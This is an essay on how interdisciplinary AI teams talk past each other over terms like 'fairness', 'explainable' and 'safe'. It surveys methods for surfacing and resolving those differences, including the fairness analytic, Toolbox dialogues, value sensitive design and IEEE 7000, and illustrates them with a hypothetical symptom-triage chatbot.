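They also disagreed about whether the data were about people. Some staff at the lead institution said that clinical records without identifying details were not "human subject data", or human data at all. A bioethicist replied that this was untrue. Part of this dispute is verbal. American research rules define human subjects partly by whether anyone can identify them, so the staff had a point about the legal category. But that category determines which projects need a certain kind of review, not whether patients have an interest in what others do with their records.

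The ethicists had little influence over the projects. The funder tied continued funding to data-collection targets, while money for the ethics teams often arrived late. One team planned a council of community members to advise on data collection, but the council had no budget for a year, and by then collection had begun. The funder also replaced some ethics teams that had scored badly in its review. The new teams came from unfunded proposals and inherited existing plans. When ethicists held office hours, most visitors brought technical questions.

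Much of this account reflects the ethicists' view. A data scientist could fairly reply that a project contracted to produce data has to do so, and that a programmer can't work out what to do next from the question "who had a say?" The study contains few interviews that would help a reader judge that reply.

### Agreeing on a word and building different things

Everyone in these consortia could support "ethically sourced" data because the phrase committed them to so little. The same thing can happen among people who write rules for AI. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts on AI regulation and design. The experts sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or challenge an AI system's decision. They also discussed a French system that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud, and explored a map of the research literature.

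One former member of an expert group that advised the EU recalled that the group's lawyers, human rights experts and practitioners all agreed that AI systems must be explainable. The same person later met lawyers debating whether a piece of software counted as "high-risk", and felt they had lost sight of what the group wanted to protect. Another former member admitted that the group had adopted a principle nobody could fully satisfy.

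Schmude and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "explainable". Suppose the French system flags a woman after her declared income changes. She would learn from a descriptive explanation that the change raised her score, and from a normative one why the agency treats such a change as grounds for suspicion and what entitles it to score her at all. An engineer could supply the descriptive explanation and consider the job done while a lawyer was still waiting for the normative one. Both could say they support explainability, much as all four readers could sign the video service's brief.

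"Fairness" can hide differences in the same way. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), several AI practitioners defined it as the absence of favouritism or discrimination in a model's decisions. ProPublica and Northpointe could both have accepted that definition. Only a few practitioners reported using explicit measures of fairness, and many teams documented it inconsistently or not at all, so two colleagues with different measures in mind could have worked together without noticing the difference.

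"Ethics" can mean either a procedure or a subject. In *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* (2021), AI health researchers described the ethics of their own work mainly as data governance, meaning privacy, safe storage and consent, and treated AI's effects on society as a separate matter. If such a researcher says that a project's ethics are in order, a philosopher may hear a much larger claim than the researcher intended.

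### Disagreeing over a word

People can also quarrel when they want much the same thing. Designers who study how people can challenge automated decisions call this ability "contestability". Some of the experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed had never heard the term, and one said "redress" instead. The interviews recorded no quarrel over these words, but a lawyer who hears a designer demand contestability might object that the law already provides redress. The designer might only want an ombudsman or a mediation service, which the lawyer has no reason to oppose.

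The word "AI" causes a similar problem. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 26 researchers, held between March and August 2025, and on its authors' own experience, covering 38 projects in all. Most of the interviewees worked at universities in rich countries, and they were developing AI for causes such as public health and wildlife conservation. One said the charities and public bodies they approached were often worried about a different kind of AI from the one being offered. For example, a shelter that refuses "AI" because it doesn't want a chatbot counselling teenagers might welcome a program that helps staff plan their visits.

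Sometimes a simple question is enough to prevent the quarrel. In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) studied their own attempt to map the field of AI ethics. The six came from fields including sociology, law, philosophy, anthropology and computer science. At the end, each wrote down the moments when the project had changed direction, and they compared their lists. One such moment came when David Moats told the others that he could not produce a map that "works", and a colleague asked what he meant. Moats had been looking for separate clusters of papers that would reveal controversies. His colleague used maps to find broad patterns, and could have been satisfied with a map that Moats considered a failure.

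### The definition that a computer can use

When a team doesn't settle what a word means, the developers may end up settling it when they write the software, because a program needs something to calculate. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Its database records past bills but not need, so the developers train a system to predict bills. An uninsured patient with a serious illness may have small bills because she has avoided the doctor, and the system will rank her low. Cost has become the definition of need without anyone arguing for it, because the developers started work before anyone offered another definition they could use.

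One interviewee in the consortia study saw this happening with fairness. The interviewee said computer scientists might use a quantitative definition that captures only a narrow part of what most people mean by the word.

Students may learn this habit early. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three early-career AI researchers, draw on 16 hours of recorded conversation about their own experiences. They describe a university assignment in which students used medical records to model insurance risk. Students were told to "clean" the data by deleting people whose data lay far from the norm. In a discussion question, they had to consider whom this removed and whether the model would serve those people worse. But a program marked the assignment, and students had no room to contest the deletions. Marks for the final project depended on standard performance measures. Students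 could therefore lose marks for building a model that worked for unusual patients, even if they had argued in the discussion that a good model should.

Three people's recollections cannot show how common such teaching is. Deleting outliers is also sometimes right, as when a typing error makes a patient 710 years old. But the example shows how a definition can prevail without anyone defending it. The discussion question and the marking scheme implied different ideas of a good model, and only the marking scheme affected the students' grades.

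Engineers can rightly reply that a definition they can code is at least one that others can inspect. The hospital's critics can point to the uninsured patient because they know what the system predicts, though they may not get the chance until it is in use.

### Finding out when the design is fixed

A misunderstanding is harder to fix the later people discover it. One of Schmude and colleagues' experts said that technical explanations were often missing only because nobody had thought about them at the beginning. If a welfare agency decides after a year that claimants should be able to learn why the system flagged them, it may not have kept the necessary records.

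Majumdar and colleagues heard of similar delays. One team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had. The partner first believed it had the data the project needed, then realised it had never collected them. In a wildlife project, a senior official was enthusiastic about using AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers were better armed. The official and the rangers presumably both wanted to protect the animals. They disagreed about what would help, and the researchers learned this only when they talked to the rangers.

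Moats and colleagues discovered several differences partway through and welcomed them. Moats had assumed that "interdisciplinary" work meant people from different fields working together directly. His colleagues pointed out that it could also mean a computer scientist thinking alone about ethics, or a social scientist criticising a system from outside. The group replaced his question with a broader one about the forms interdisciplinary work takes. They were able to do so because, for most of them, this was an informal side project without deadlines or promised results. The consortia had promised their funder data by certain dates, so changing the question halfway through would have put their funding at risk.

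### Would shared definitions have helped?

Many people think that teams should define their terms before they start. Moats and colleagues quote Tim Gardam of the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research, who in a 2019 speech called some clarity of definition a "precondition" for building better evidence about AI. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026) points out that even "tool" is ambiguous, since social scientists may use it to mean a method or a framework. It recommends that teams discuss their terms at the start.

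Defining terms early would probably have prevented some of the failures above. If an engineer and a lawyer each wrote down what an explanation should contain, they would notice the difference before anyone built anything. The shelter and the researchers could have cleared up what they meant by "AI" in one conversation. Defining terms also takes little time compared with half a year of searching for data that do not exist. But a definition helps only if the people doing the work use it. The EU's expert group did define explainability, and in its guidelines it asks for both the reasons for deploying a system and an account of how the system reached a decision. Schmude and colleagues report, however, that many policy texts calling for explainability leave open whether an explanation should cover a single decision or the whole system.

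Moats and colleagues object that settling meanings in advance favours disciplines that begin with definitions over those that begin with observation. Their evidence includes two focus groups, of five to seven people each, with researchers and practitioners in AI ethics. One participant recalled a social scientist who had refused to define key terms so that everyone could feel a connection to them. The participant thought the refusal ended the discussion. A social scientist in the group, annoyed by the story, replied that finding out where a term is unclear is part of the work. So people from different disciplines may disagree about whether to define words as well as what they mean.

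The objection is sound against imposing one definition on everyone, but much weaker against asking each person to explain what they mean. Moats and colleagues learned from their differences over "works" and "interdisciplinary" only after somebody had noticed them, and it took a direct question to reveal the difference over "works". They also knew and trusted each other. When they showed their maps to the focus groups, the main result was disagreement, which at first disappointed them. A team that has to deliver software will also need to settle some meanings eventually, because the programmer has to turn them into code.

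### Puzzle solvers and stewards

Some disagreements would remain even if everybody defined their terms perfectly. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli argue in *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) that data scientists are divided between two outlooks. Atomists see themselves as puzzle solvers. They think facts and values are separate, and that scientists should establish the facts and leave policy-makers to decide what to do with them. Holists think facts and values are inseparable, and see themselves as stewards who understand the technology better than the public does and therefore have a duty to protect people from it.

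Greene and colleagues developed this account to explain the anger after major AI conferences began asking authors about the ethical effects of their research. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a section on broader impact and had ethics experts review papers that the technical reviewers had flagged. Holists think this makes researchers face consequences that they are well placed to foresee. Atomists fear that vague and subjective standards will stop good ideas early. In an example from Greene and colleagues, a reviewer might reject a paper on a method for explaining a language model because the model is biased, even though the method is partly meant to expose such bias. Atomists also point to what happened to Soviet science when it had to fit Marxist philosophy. Holists draw on history too, and fear experts who become very good at predicting and controlling people without asking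 what purpose this serves.

The two sides could agree on what "ethics", "bias" and "impact" mean and still disagree about whether a data scientist should be responsible for them. Such a disagreement may explain one incident in the consortia, when ethicists wanted to join discussions about privacy tools and the data collection team thought that ethics should stay out of the team's "lane". An ethicist could see this as defending territory, but the team may have sincerely believed in a division of labour, as atomists do. It is unclear from the interviews which it was.

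Greene and colleagues associate atomism with engineering, computer science and economics, and holism with law and the humanities. They based their account on philosophy and history, not on a survey, and they admit that it hides differences among data scientists. One data scientist in the consortia study does not fit the pattern, since he led ethics work through hackathons and his team came to share a commitment to justice without any ethicist taking part. A person's training is therefore an unreliable guide to their outlook.

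### Who gets to decide

If people understand each other and still disagree, somebody has to decide. In one consortium, it was the principal investigator, the scientist in charge, whose university held the main grant and passed money on to the others. According to an interviewee, the investigator had promised the funder that the data would be completely open. That ruled out proposals such as "smart contracts", programs that can enforce conditions on the use of data. Colleagues protested that this was not how an interdisciplinary project should work. Everyone seems to have understood what "open" meant, so a better definition would not have helped them or paid for the community council.

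Universities also influence which meaning of "success" prevails. A charity usually counts a project as successful if the software helps the people it serves, while for a doctoral student success means publishing papers. One researcher told Majumdar and colleagues that a student could spend months getting a system to work in the field with no clear route to a paper. Another had "smuggled" fieldwork into papers about new methods, and added technical improvements of little use, because reviewers wanted novelty. These researchers knew what their partners needed, but their careers depended on publishing.

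Budgets and rank therefore explain some failures that definitions cannot, but they don't explain everything in the consortia. The funder had the most power, and it had made ethics a condition of the money. One of its officers said that ethics was meant to be "front and center". Yet the projects' firm targets were for data. One likely reason is that a manager can count patient records, whereas nobody could check whether a team had "ethically sourced" its data until somebody defined the term. The vague wording probably weakened the ethicists, who also had little authority to clarify it because others had set the goals before some of them arrived.

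If this is right, a team that gets only a glossary or only a bigger ethics budget will be disappointed. None of these studies compared projects that differed in just one of these respects, but a funder with forty similar projects could randomly choose half of them to write down, in the first month, what their main ethical terms require. Within each half, it could randomly choose ten projects and give their ethics teams their own money from the first day and a veto over one milestone. A year later, reviewers who did not know which projects had received which measures could count how often an ethical concern had changed the design. The written definitions should make most of the difference if words are the main problem, and the money and veto should if power is. If each measure depends on the other, only the ten projects that received both should do much better than the rest.

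## Methods for finding out what colleagues mean

Asking colleagues to write down what they mean by a word is a good start, but people leave out whatever their field takes for granted. An engineer who defines "safe" may not say whose safety she means, because nobody in her field asks. Several groups of researchers have therefore developed methods that use questions, statements or concrete cases to find out what was left out.

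Suppose a health service is building a chatbot that tells people with symptoms whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The team includes an engineer, an emergency doctor, a lawyer and a patients' representative. They all agree that the chatbot must be safe.

### Questions about six dimensions

Mulligan and colleagues drew up a "fairness analytic", a list of nearly twenty questions that people from different disciplines can answer to explain what they mean by fairness. They modelled it on an earlier list for privacy. Most of the questions also work for other values, and the table gives them with "safety" in place of "fairness".

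| Dimension | Questions |
|---|---|
| Theory | What is safety for, and why does it matter here? What is its opposite? What is a clear example of it? |
| Relationship to society | How is safety related to justice? From whose point of view do we judge it? Where does the system begin and end? |
| Unfairness (here, lack of safety) | What would make the chatbot unsafe? Who would be responsible? What harm would follow? |
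| Protection | What should safety provide, and to whom? Which groups do we compare? |
| Provision | Who has to keep people safe? By what means? Who puts those means in place? |
| Context | Where does the requirement apply? Is it a strict rule, or do we judge case by case? When do we check? |

Each member could answer alone before the team compares answers. Under theory, the doctor might say that the opposite of "safe" is "harmful", while the lawyer says "negligent". If a chatbot gives a user the best advice available but the advice is wrong, the doctor may then call the chatbot unsafe while the lawyer calls it safe.

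The answer to the question about where the system ends, under relationship to society, can change which design is safer. Suppose 10,000 people report chest pain and 100 of them are having a heart attack. A cautious chatbot sends everyone to hospital. A selective one sends 2,000 people, including 95 of the 100, and misses five. If the system is only the chatbot, the cautious version is safer. But it causes 9,900 unnecessary visits, against 1,905 for the selective version. If every 1,000 unnecessary visits delay treatment enough to seriously harm one other patient, the cautious version harms about ten people and the selective version about seven, including the five it missed. An engineer who counts only the chatbot's users and a doctor who counts everyone in the waiting room could disagree about which version is safer without noticing that they define the system differently.

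Under lack of safety, the doctor might list missed emergencies, the lawyer might list leaked records, and the patients' representative might list a frightened user who loses a week's wages to a taxi fare and a day off work. Under protection, the question is whether the chatbot has to be equally safe for people who write poor English, or only safe on average. Under provision, the engineer may assume the hospital will have a nurse check doubtful cases, while the hospital assumes the software will handle them. Under context, the questions are whether "always refer chest pain" is a rule without exceptions, and whether anyone will check the chatbot's safety after its launch.

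Mulligan and colleagues tried the tool on the COMPAS dispute, where it separated questions that the two sides had treated as one, such as whether they were judging the score or the whole process of deciding on bail. But they already knew how that dispute had gone, and classifying a past disagreement is easier than preventing a new one. Only the tool's inventors use it in their paper. They expect it to be most useful early in a project, and one of them hoped to use it in pilot studies of risk scores in 16 Californian counties. A fair test would have some new teams work through the tool's questions and others hold an unstructured meeting of the same length, then count the differences in meaning that each group found before anyone wrote code.

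### Rating statements together

The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, based at Michigan State University, asks each member of a team to rate how far they agree with statements about research and values. The group then discusses the ratings. People who work on the same project often assume that they also share standards of good research. According to naturalsciences.ch, a Swiss site with guidance for researchers, Toolbox brings out such assumptions with simple philosophical questions, such as "What kinds of data constitute scientific evidence?"

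The chatbot team might rate this statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree): "A few patients' stories can be enough to show that the chatbot is unsafe." The doctor gives it a 5, because one death that the chatbot could have prevented would make her withdraw it. The engineer gives it a 1, because a million users will always have a few bad stories. They have found a disagreement about evidence that might otherwise have come up only after the first complaint. Similar ratings are also worth discussing, because people may have different reasons for them. The lawyer and the patients' representative may both choose 4, the lawyer because a few stories can start a lawsuit and the representative because patients know things that the statistics leave out.

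According to *Toolbox Sessions*, the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative's staff first consult the team and design the session with it. After the session, they write a report with recommendations and meet the team again to discuss it. The service costs money, but a team could write a dozen statements itself. The best statements are probably ones that one member would reject and another would find too obvious to mention.

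The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative reports using this method in hundreds of sessions with thousands of participants. *Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue*, a chapter on 20 workshops with scientific teams, reports that some participants formed views on philosophical questions about science where they previously had none. It also reports that participants became better at judging how similar their colleagues' views were, and their answers to questionnaires after the workshops supported this finding.

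The improvement in judging colleagues' views is the more important result, because it is close to what a team wants from such a method. A lawyer who arrives thinking that everyone agrees about evidence, and leaves knowing that they don't, has learned something useful. However, these changes in what people believed about each other don't show that the teams went on to do better work, or that an ordinary conversation of the same length would have taught them less. Forming new views may also have a drawback, since people who had no opinion about a question now have one to defend.

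### When the values really do conflict

In *Improving philosophical dialogue interventions to better resolve problematic value pluralism*, Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley (2021) conclude that structured dialogue does a good deal to help teams detect conflicts between their values but less to help them deal with those conflicts. All three are members of the Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, so they had no obvious reason to understate what its dialogues can do.

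One method is for a team to list the values that bear on a decision and then ask whether differences between members' values are causing trouble. Many differences are harmless, and some are useful because people who care about different things notice different risks. Differences are easy to miss when people use the same word. "Sustainability", for instance, can mean that there are enough resources to go round or that a natural system keeps working.

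If its members disagree, the team has five options. Suppose the doctor wants the chatbot to send people to hospital whenever there is any doubt, while the patients' representative wants to spare them needless fear and expense.

- **Give up.** The team dissolves. This can be reasonable if the conflict is deep and affects nearly everything the team does.
- **Dodge.** The team changes the project to avoid the conflict. For example, the chatbot could book appointments and leave symptoms alone.
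- **Select.** The team adopts the values of some members. It might follow the doctor and accept the needless visits.
- **Compromise.** Everyone keeps some of what they care about. The chatbot might refer every case of chest pain but tell people with mild rashes to wait.
- **Integrate.** The team develops a new shared value out of the old ones. It might decide that nobody should be left alone with a worrying symptom, and have a nurse call doubtful cases back within ten minutes.

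A team that selects, compromises or integrates still has to articulate the values it has settled on, record them in words an outsider could understand, enact them in its daily work, and evaluate whether people are following them and whether they help. "We accept up to twenty needless referrals to avoid one missed heart attack" is a much better record than "We put patients first", because the team can check it against what the chatbot does.

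Building both versions may not remove the need to choose between them. Laursen and colleagues discuss climate modellers who disagree about how much to discount future costs. At a rate of 5% a year, damage of €100 million in twenty years counts as about €38 million today, and at 1%, about €82 million. A reviewer of their paper suggested running the model at both rates. Laursen and colleagues reply that a sponsor may need a single answer, and that someone who thinks one of the rates is morally wrong may refuse to endorse it.

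The steps can also make a team's values consistent without making them good. *Basic steps for dealing with problematic value pluralism*, a blog post for research teams by Laursen, Crowley and Gonnerman, gives an invented example in which two people lead a government-funded study of water quality. A resident tells them that the water smells odd. Looking into it would go beyond the contract, so one leader overrules the other and ignores the warning, although people could be poisoned. The team then has clear but bad guidance from its values. In the post, "value" means any desire that directs action, which is a held value, so the team still has to ask whether the values it has agreed on are justified. Selecting is the riskiest option in this respect, because the selected values may simply be those of the most powerful member.

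The definition is also so broad that it includes passing whims. One reader asked whether every disagreement in a team would then count as a disagreement about values. Crowley replied that he did not know how to draw a narrower line, but that people who share values can still disagree about what follows from them. For example, if the doctor and the engineer on the chatbot team both want to prevent deaths but disagree about how many the cautious version would prevent, they need better data rather than a compromise between their values.

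### From possible solutions to a test case

*Maximizing team synergy in AI-related interdisciplinary groups* (Bisconti, Orsitto and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed specifically for AI. A team works through its four phases in a group discussion.

The team first defines the "hypothesis space", which in machine learning is the set of models from which a training program selects one, and here is the set of solutions that each discipline would accept. The engineer might list a chatbot that answers freely, a fixed questionnaire, and a program that summarises symptoms for a nurse. The lawyer rules out free answers because nobody could defend them in court. The patients' representative rules out the questionnaire because people with unusual symptoms would get stuck. This leaves only the summary for a nurse, which the team has found without first agreeing on what "safe" means.

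The team next compiles a common lexicon, which maps what each discipline means by the key terms and need not contain one definition of each. In the third phase, the team tests its understanding on a realistic scenario. For example, a man of sixty writes to the system at two in the morning that his chest feels tight and that he has eaten a large curry. The members discuss how he would use the system, what could go wrong and what good it could do. Each member then proposes indicators of success. The doctor may propose the share of heart attacks that the system misses, and the lawyer may propose the share of cases in which the hospital could later reconstruct why the system gave its advice.

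In the last phase, self-assessment, the team compares these indicators. If they fit together well enough, the team moves on to the design. Otherwise, it starts again with the hypothesis space.

The scenario is the most useful part, because people find it harder to agree on empty words when they have to say what should happen to the man with the curry. The self-assessment is flawed because Bisconti and colleagues treat differing evaluations as a sign that people still misunderstand each other. The doctor and the lawyer may understand each other perfectly and want different things, and another round will not change that. A team could tell the two cases apart by having each member explain a colleague's indicator until the colleague says, "Yes, that's what I mean." If everyone can do this and they still disagree, they need to make a decision, and Laursen and colleagues' five options would help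 them do so.

Bisconti and colleagues proposed a method but left its first trial for later work. They argue that a mixed group using it would have seen that a tool like COMPAS needs a model people can inspect. Perhaps the group would have, but they wrote this six years after ProPublica's article, when the problem was well known.

### Habits for a long collaboration

The methods described so far take an afternoon or a few meetings. *Reciprocal Collaboration* recommends habits for the whole of a project. It warns against the "parachute" approach, in which a team calls in an outsider to advise on one point, such as ethics, and gives them no say in anything else. Humanities scholars can also treat computing researchers this way, when they want them to build a tool but take no interest in the questions they would like to study.

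Collaborators should discuss their terms early and explain what counts as a new or important result in their field. They should describe the research problem to each other over several rounds, since one may see bias as a fault in a program's performance and another as a fault in society. They should identify the values that matter where people will use the system, write down the ones they share, and use that list to guide decisions. They should also talk about their personal habits and beliefs, because two sociologists may differ in how they work as much as a sociologist and an engineer do.

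This is sensible advice, but the paper presents it as work in progress, based on its authors' experience and on the history of galleries, libraries, archives and museums that merged or began collaborating. That history gives the advice some support. In a study of five merged institutions in Australia and New Zealand, staff reported growing respect for each other's skills. But where managers used a merger to cut jobs, people tended to retreat into their own professions. A team whose members fear for their jobs may therefore gain little from discussing their assumptions, even in a well-run meeting.

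### A weekend of building something

People may also learn what their colleagues mean by making something together. In *Harnessing Interdisciplinarity to Promote the Ethical Design of AI Systems*, Patel, Webb and colleagues describe an "ethical hackathon" they ran in a British city in the summer of 2018. A hackathon is an event where teams compete to build software in a day or two. Thirty people, nearly all students, worked in mixed teams on tools to give users more power online. They heard talks on ethics and data protection, and nine mentors advised them. The winners designed a tool that lets large companies check their past hiring for discrimination.

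Patel and colleagues call the event a success overall. Of the eight people who returned the closing questionnaire, seven rated their enjoyment at 7 out of 10 or higher. Only five people filled in both the opening and closing questionnaires, and four of them had become more confident about dealing with ethical issues in their own work. Five people are too few to show much, and becoming more confident doesn't mean they became more skilled.

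The observations are more informative and less positive. Once a team had chosen its project, ethics usually came second to programming. Technical members tended to lead, and others sometimes ended up designing logos. A law student described themselves as the "weak link". A social science student wondered whether the team had the right to use certain Twitter data, but kept quiet because the answer might have ended the project. A better definition of "ethical" would not have helped that student, because the team had already committed to its project.

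The rules of the contest probably contributed. Two of the five judging criteria concerned ethics, and the other three were the business case, the design and how close the tool was to working. Patel and colleagues now recommend starting with short exercises on ethical cases, and asking for a sketch or mock-up so that everyone can contribute. They would also drop the word "hackathon", which suggests that programmers are in charge. A team could go further and give one member the job of raising objections, with marks for each good one.

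### One definition, or several with labels

These methods have different aims. Some people want a team to finish with one agreed definition. Ten hospitals cannot add up their "safety incidents" if each counts something different, and a supplier cannot promise to meet a requirement that people interpret differently. A single definition also lets newcomers and outsiders know what the team is trying to do.

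Mulligan and colleagues would rather keep the different meanings and make them explicit. They argue that a value such as fairness is used differently in law, politics and engineering, and that people will keep disputing what it requires. A single definition would probably come from whichever discipline has the most influence, and people would eventually forget that anyone had chosen it. Elliott and Korf take a similar view of the four concepts of "value" they found in the philosophy of science, where writers can say which one they mean.

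The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mulligan and colleagues accept that a team may settle on a shared meaning for a particular project, but they oppose one definition for everybody. The chatbot team could replace "safe" in its technical documents with "missed emergencies", "needless referrals" and "leaked records". All ten hospitals can then use one exact definition of each term. This is better than a vague word or a forced agreement, but it doesn't settle how many needless referrals are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. It also takes discipline, because someone will eventually tell the press that the chatbot is "safe", and people will interpret the word in their own ways.

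### When a loose word helps

A team can sometimes work together without agreeing on meanings. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution. Amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared, and trappers wanted to be paid. They cooperated for decades without agreeing on what the work was for. Star and Griesemer attributed this to "boundary objects", things that several groups can use in their own ways but all recognise as the same. The museum's specimens and the map of California were both boundary objects.

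The museum's purpose was loose, but the groups exchanged exact information. Collectors had to record on standard forms where and when they had caught each animal. Each group also knew precisely what it wanted for itself. The museum example therefore gives only limited support to people who sometimes cite it to defend vague mission statements.

Mulligan and colleagues see their list of questions as a related kind of object, one that people use to work out where their disciplines meet. They quote a description of such objects as aligning groups "just long enough" to understand a problem and pass on what the others need to know. Everyone can then go back to their own vocabulary.

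"Safety" can work in this way while the chatbot team is raising money or dividing up the work. The doctor can study missed emergencies while the lawyer studies data protection, and neither has to give anything up for the other. The looseness starts to hide a conflict when they have to agree on a single thing, such as a budget, a dataset or the threshold at which the chatbot sends someone to hospital. The engineer has to set that threshold, and if nobody has discussed it, the engineer will set it according to their own idea of safety.

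A team can check for this by asking everyone what a safe chatbot would do in the same borderline case. If it sends the man with the curry to hospital and he turns out to have indigestion, was that a success or a failure? If all four members give the same answer for different reasons, they don't need to agree on a definition yet. If their answers differ, they should settle the question before the engineer sets the threshold.

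## Turning a value into a design requirement

Even if the chatbot team agrees that the man with the curry should go to hospital, somebody still has to turn that agreement, and values such as safety and privacy, into requirements that an engineer can implement and a tester can check.

The best-known method for turning values into design requirements is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1980s. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) gives the method's usual definition of a value as "what a person or group of people consider to be important in life". This definition covers any value people hold, justified or not. A later version adds "with a focus on ethics and morality", and Van de Poel, in *Design for values* (2024), thinks that designers who use such methods are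 actually looking for justified values.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. One of their cases is an office without windows where a large screen shows live video of a nearby university square. The conceptual investigation covers which values are at stake, what they mean and whose they are. The office workers gain a view and may work better as a result. People crossing the square never use the screen, but they lose some privacy because strangers they cannot see are watching them. The empirical investigation examines how people actually respond to the video, through surveys, interviews or observation. The technical investigation examines the equipment, and could include testing whether blurring faces would protect the passers-by without spoiling the view.

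A team can begin with a value, a technology or a setting, according to Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, a short practical guide. Findings from one investigation can then lead the team to revisit another. For example, if interviews show that passers-by mind being recorded much more than being seen, the team has to reconsider what privacy means in the square.

### From privacy to a deletion rule

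These investigations help a team decide which values matter, but an engineer still needs to know what to build. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, proposed a "values hierarchy" for this step. It has general values at the top, norms for the particular setting in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. For the chatbot, one branch might be:

- **Value:** privacy.
- **Norm:** collect no more than is needed, and keep it no longer than is needed.
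- **Requirement:** delete each user's messages after 30 days.

A team can also work upwards, from requirements to values, by asking what each requirement is for. If the chatbot asks every user for a date of birth, and the only reason anyone can give is marketing, that requirement serves none of the values on the team's list.

*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, points out that the steps from a value to a design requirement are translations, not logical deductions. It translates autonomy into the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions, and then into a requirement to show them all their options with the pros and cons. Someone could accept the norm but reject the requirement, because a farmer who sees twelve options at once may take the one at the top.

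The privacy branch combines several kinds of judgement. Deciding that privacy deserves protection here, and that holding little data is a good way to protect it, is a moral judgement. Holding little data is also partly a matter of law, since EU data protection rules require organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than they need it. The rules set no number of days, but a lawyer has to check that 30 is not too few. German doctors, for example, must keep patient records for ten years, so somebody has to determine whether the chatbot's messages count as patient records. Making the deletion work is a technical job that includes finding the backup copies and testing that nobody can retrieve a message on day 31.

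The choice of how long to keep messages is partly moral. Suppose that the team keeps them only to investigate complaints, and that 95% of complaints arrive within 30 days and 99% within 90. If the team chooses 30 days instead of 90, it loses the evidence for four more complaints in every hundred, but everyone's messages are deleted two months sooner. An engineer can supply the percentages, but deciding whether the earlier deletion justifies the lost evidence takes a moral judgment.

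The requirement also depends on what the team means by privacy, and Van de Poel describes three conceptions. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect little data and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a screen where they can choose, and later change, who sees their data. If it means that information goes only where people find it appropriate, the app should show symptoms to a doctor but not to an employer. The 30-day rule supports secrecy but can violate control. A woman who has logged her migraines for a year to show a neurologist would lose most of her record without being given a choice.

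### Who justifies the choice?

Critics object that value sensitive design leaves open what counts as a value. In 2011, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that it lacks a normative basis, so designers cannot tell moral values from mere preferences. A year later, Alan Borning and Michael Muller made a seemingly opposite complaint, that it too readily assumes some values are universal. Van de Poel replies that designers work among people who disagree about morality, so their method should not be based on one moral theory. He argues that designers and stakeholders should instead examine together whether there are good reasons for the values people express.

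This is a fair defence of not choosing between Mill and Kant, but it offers less help to a team that has examined the reasons and still disagrees. Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn propose moving to "virtuous practice design", which asks whether a technology helps or hinders people in developing good character. *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* responds that designers can add this question to value sensitive design without giving anything up. That seems right, though a team would then have one more kind of consideration to weigh.

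Designers most need a justification when they have to trade one value against another. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags. Van de Poel lists four ways of handling such a conflict. Designers can put both values on one scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, specify one of the values differently, or invent something that avoids the conflict, as a stronger, lighter material might. But to use one scale, designers need an exchange rate between energy and safety, and to set minimums, they have to decide how safe is safe enough. The methods show where a justification is needed but don't provide one.

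Another technique is to sort features by how people react to them. A feature that most people want is a "value flow" and usually belongs in the design, while one that some people strongly oppose is a "value dam" and should stay out. The technique would have ruled out the flatmate app's race filter, because the users it excluded would strongly oppose it, even if most users wanted it. But a few users who strongly opposed letting same-sex couples register together could block that feature in the same way, so a team also has to ask why people object, not only how strongly.

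### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Value-based engineering responds to Manders-Huits by making moral theories part of the method. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) developed it alongside IEEE 7000, a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published the standard in 2021. It is separate from the European standards that support the AI Act. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the project that prepared IEEE 7000 and the main author of its first drafts, so she is not a neutral judge of the approach.

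The method separates three things that engineers often call by one name. A core value, such as security, is one that is central to a particular system. Value qualities, which the working group on the standard preferred to call "value demonstrators", are the ways a core value shows itself. For security, these are confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). A value disposition is a technical or organisational feature that makes the qualities possible, such as encryption. The distinction matters because an engineer who hears "security" and adds encryption may think the job is done. Encryption mainly serves confidentiality. It does not improve availability and can reduce it, because a hospital that loses the key cannot read its own records.

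Spiekermann and Winkler tried the method on a start-up whose doctors see patients by video and refer them to specialists. Its business plan contained 12 values, such as convenience and efficiency. Representatives of the people the service would affect found 253 ways it might do good and 214 ways it might do harm. For instance, patients might lie to get a sick note, and doctors who rated each other might become greedy or dishonest. Several days of analysis reduced these ideas to 14 core values.

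The company's chief executive then had to rank them, and the ranking changed the product. The researchers recommended putting doctors' knowledge first, which would have meant a highly secure platform where doctors share patient data and help each other with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first, meaning that patients without money or insurance should also have access to good specialists. That required a simple help desk that stores little data. Spiekermann and Winkler give five examples of requirements for equality, and none is technical. The company would have to persuade specialists to treat poor patients at prices those patients could afford.

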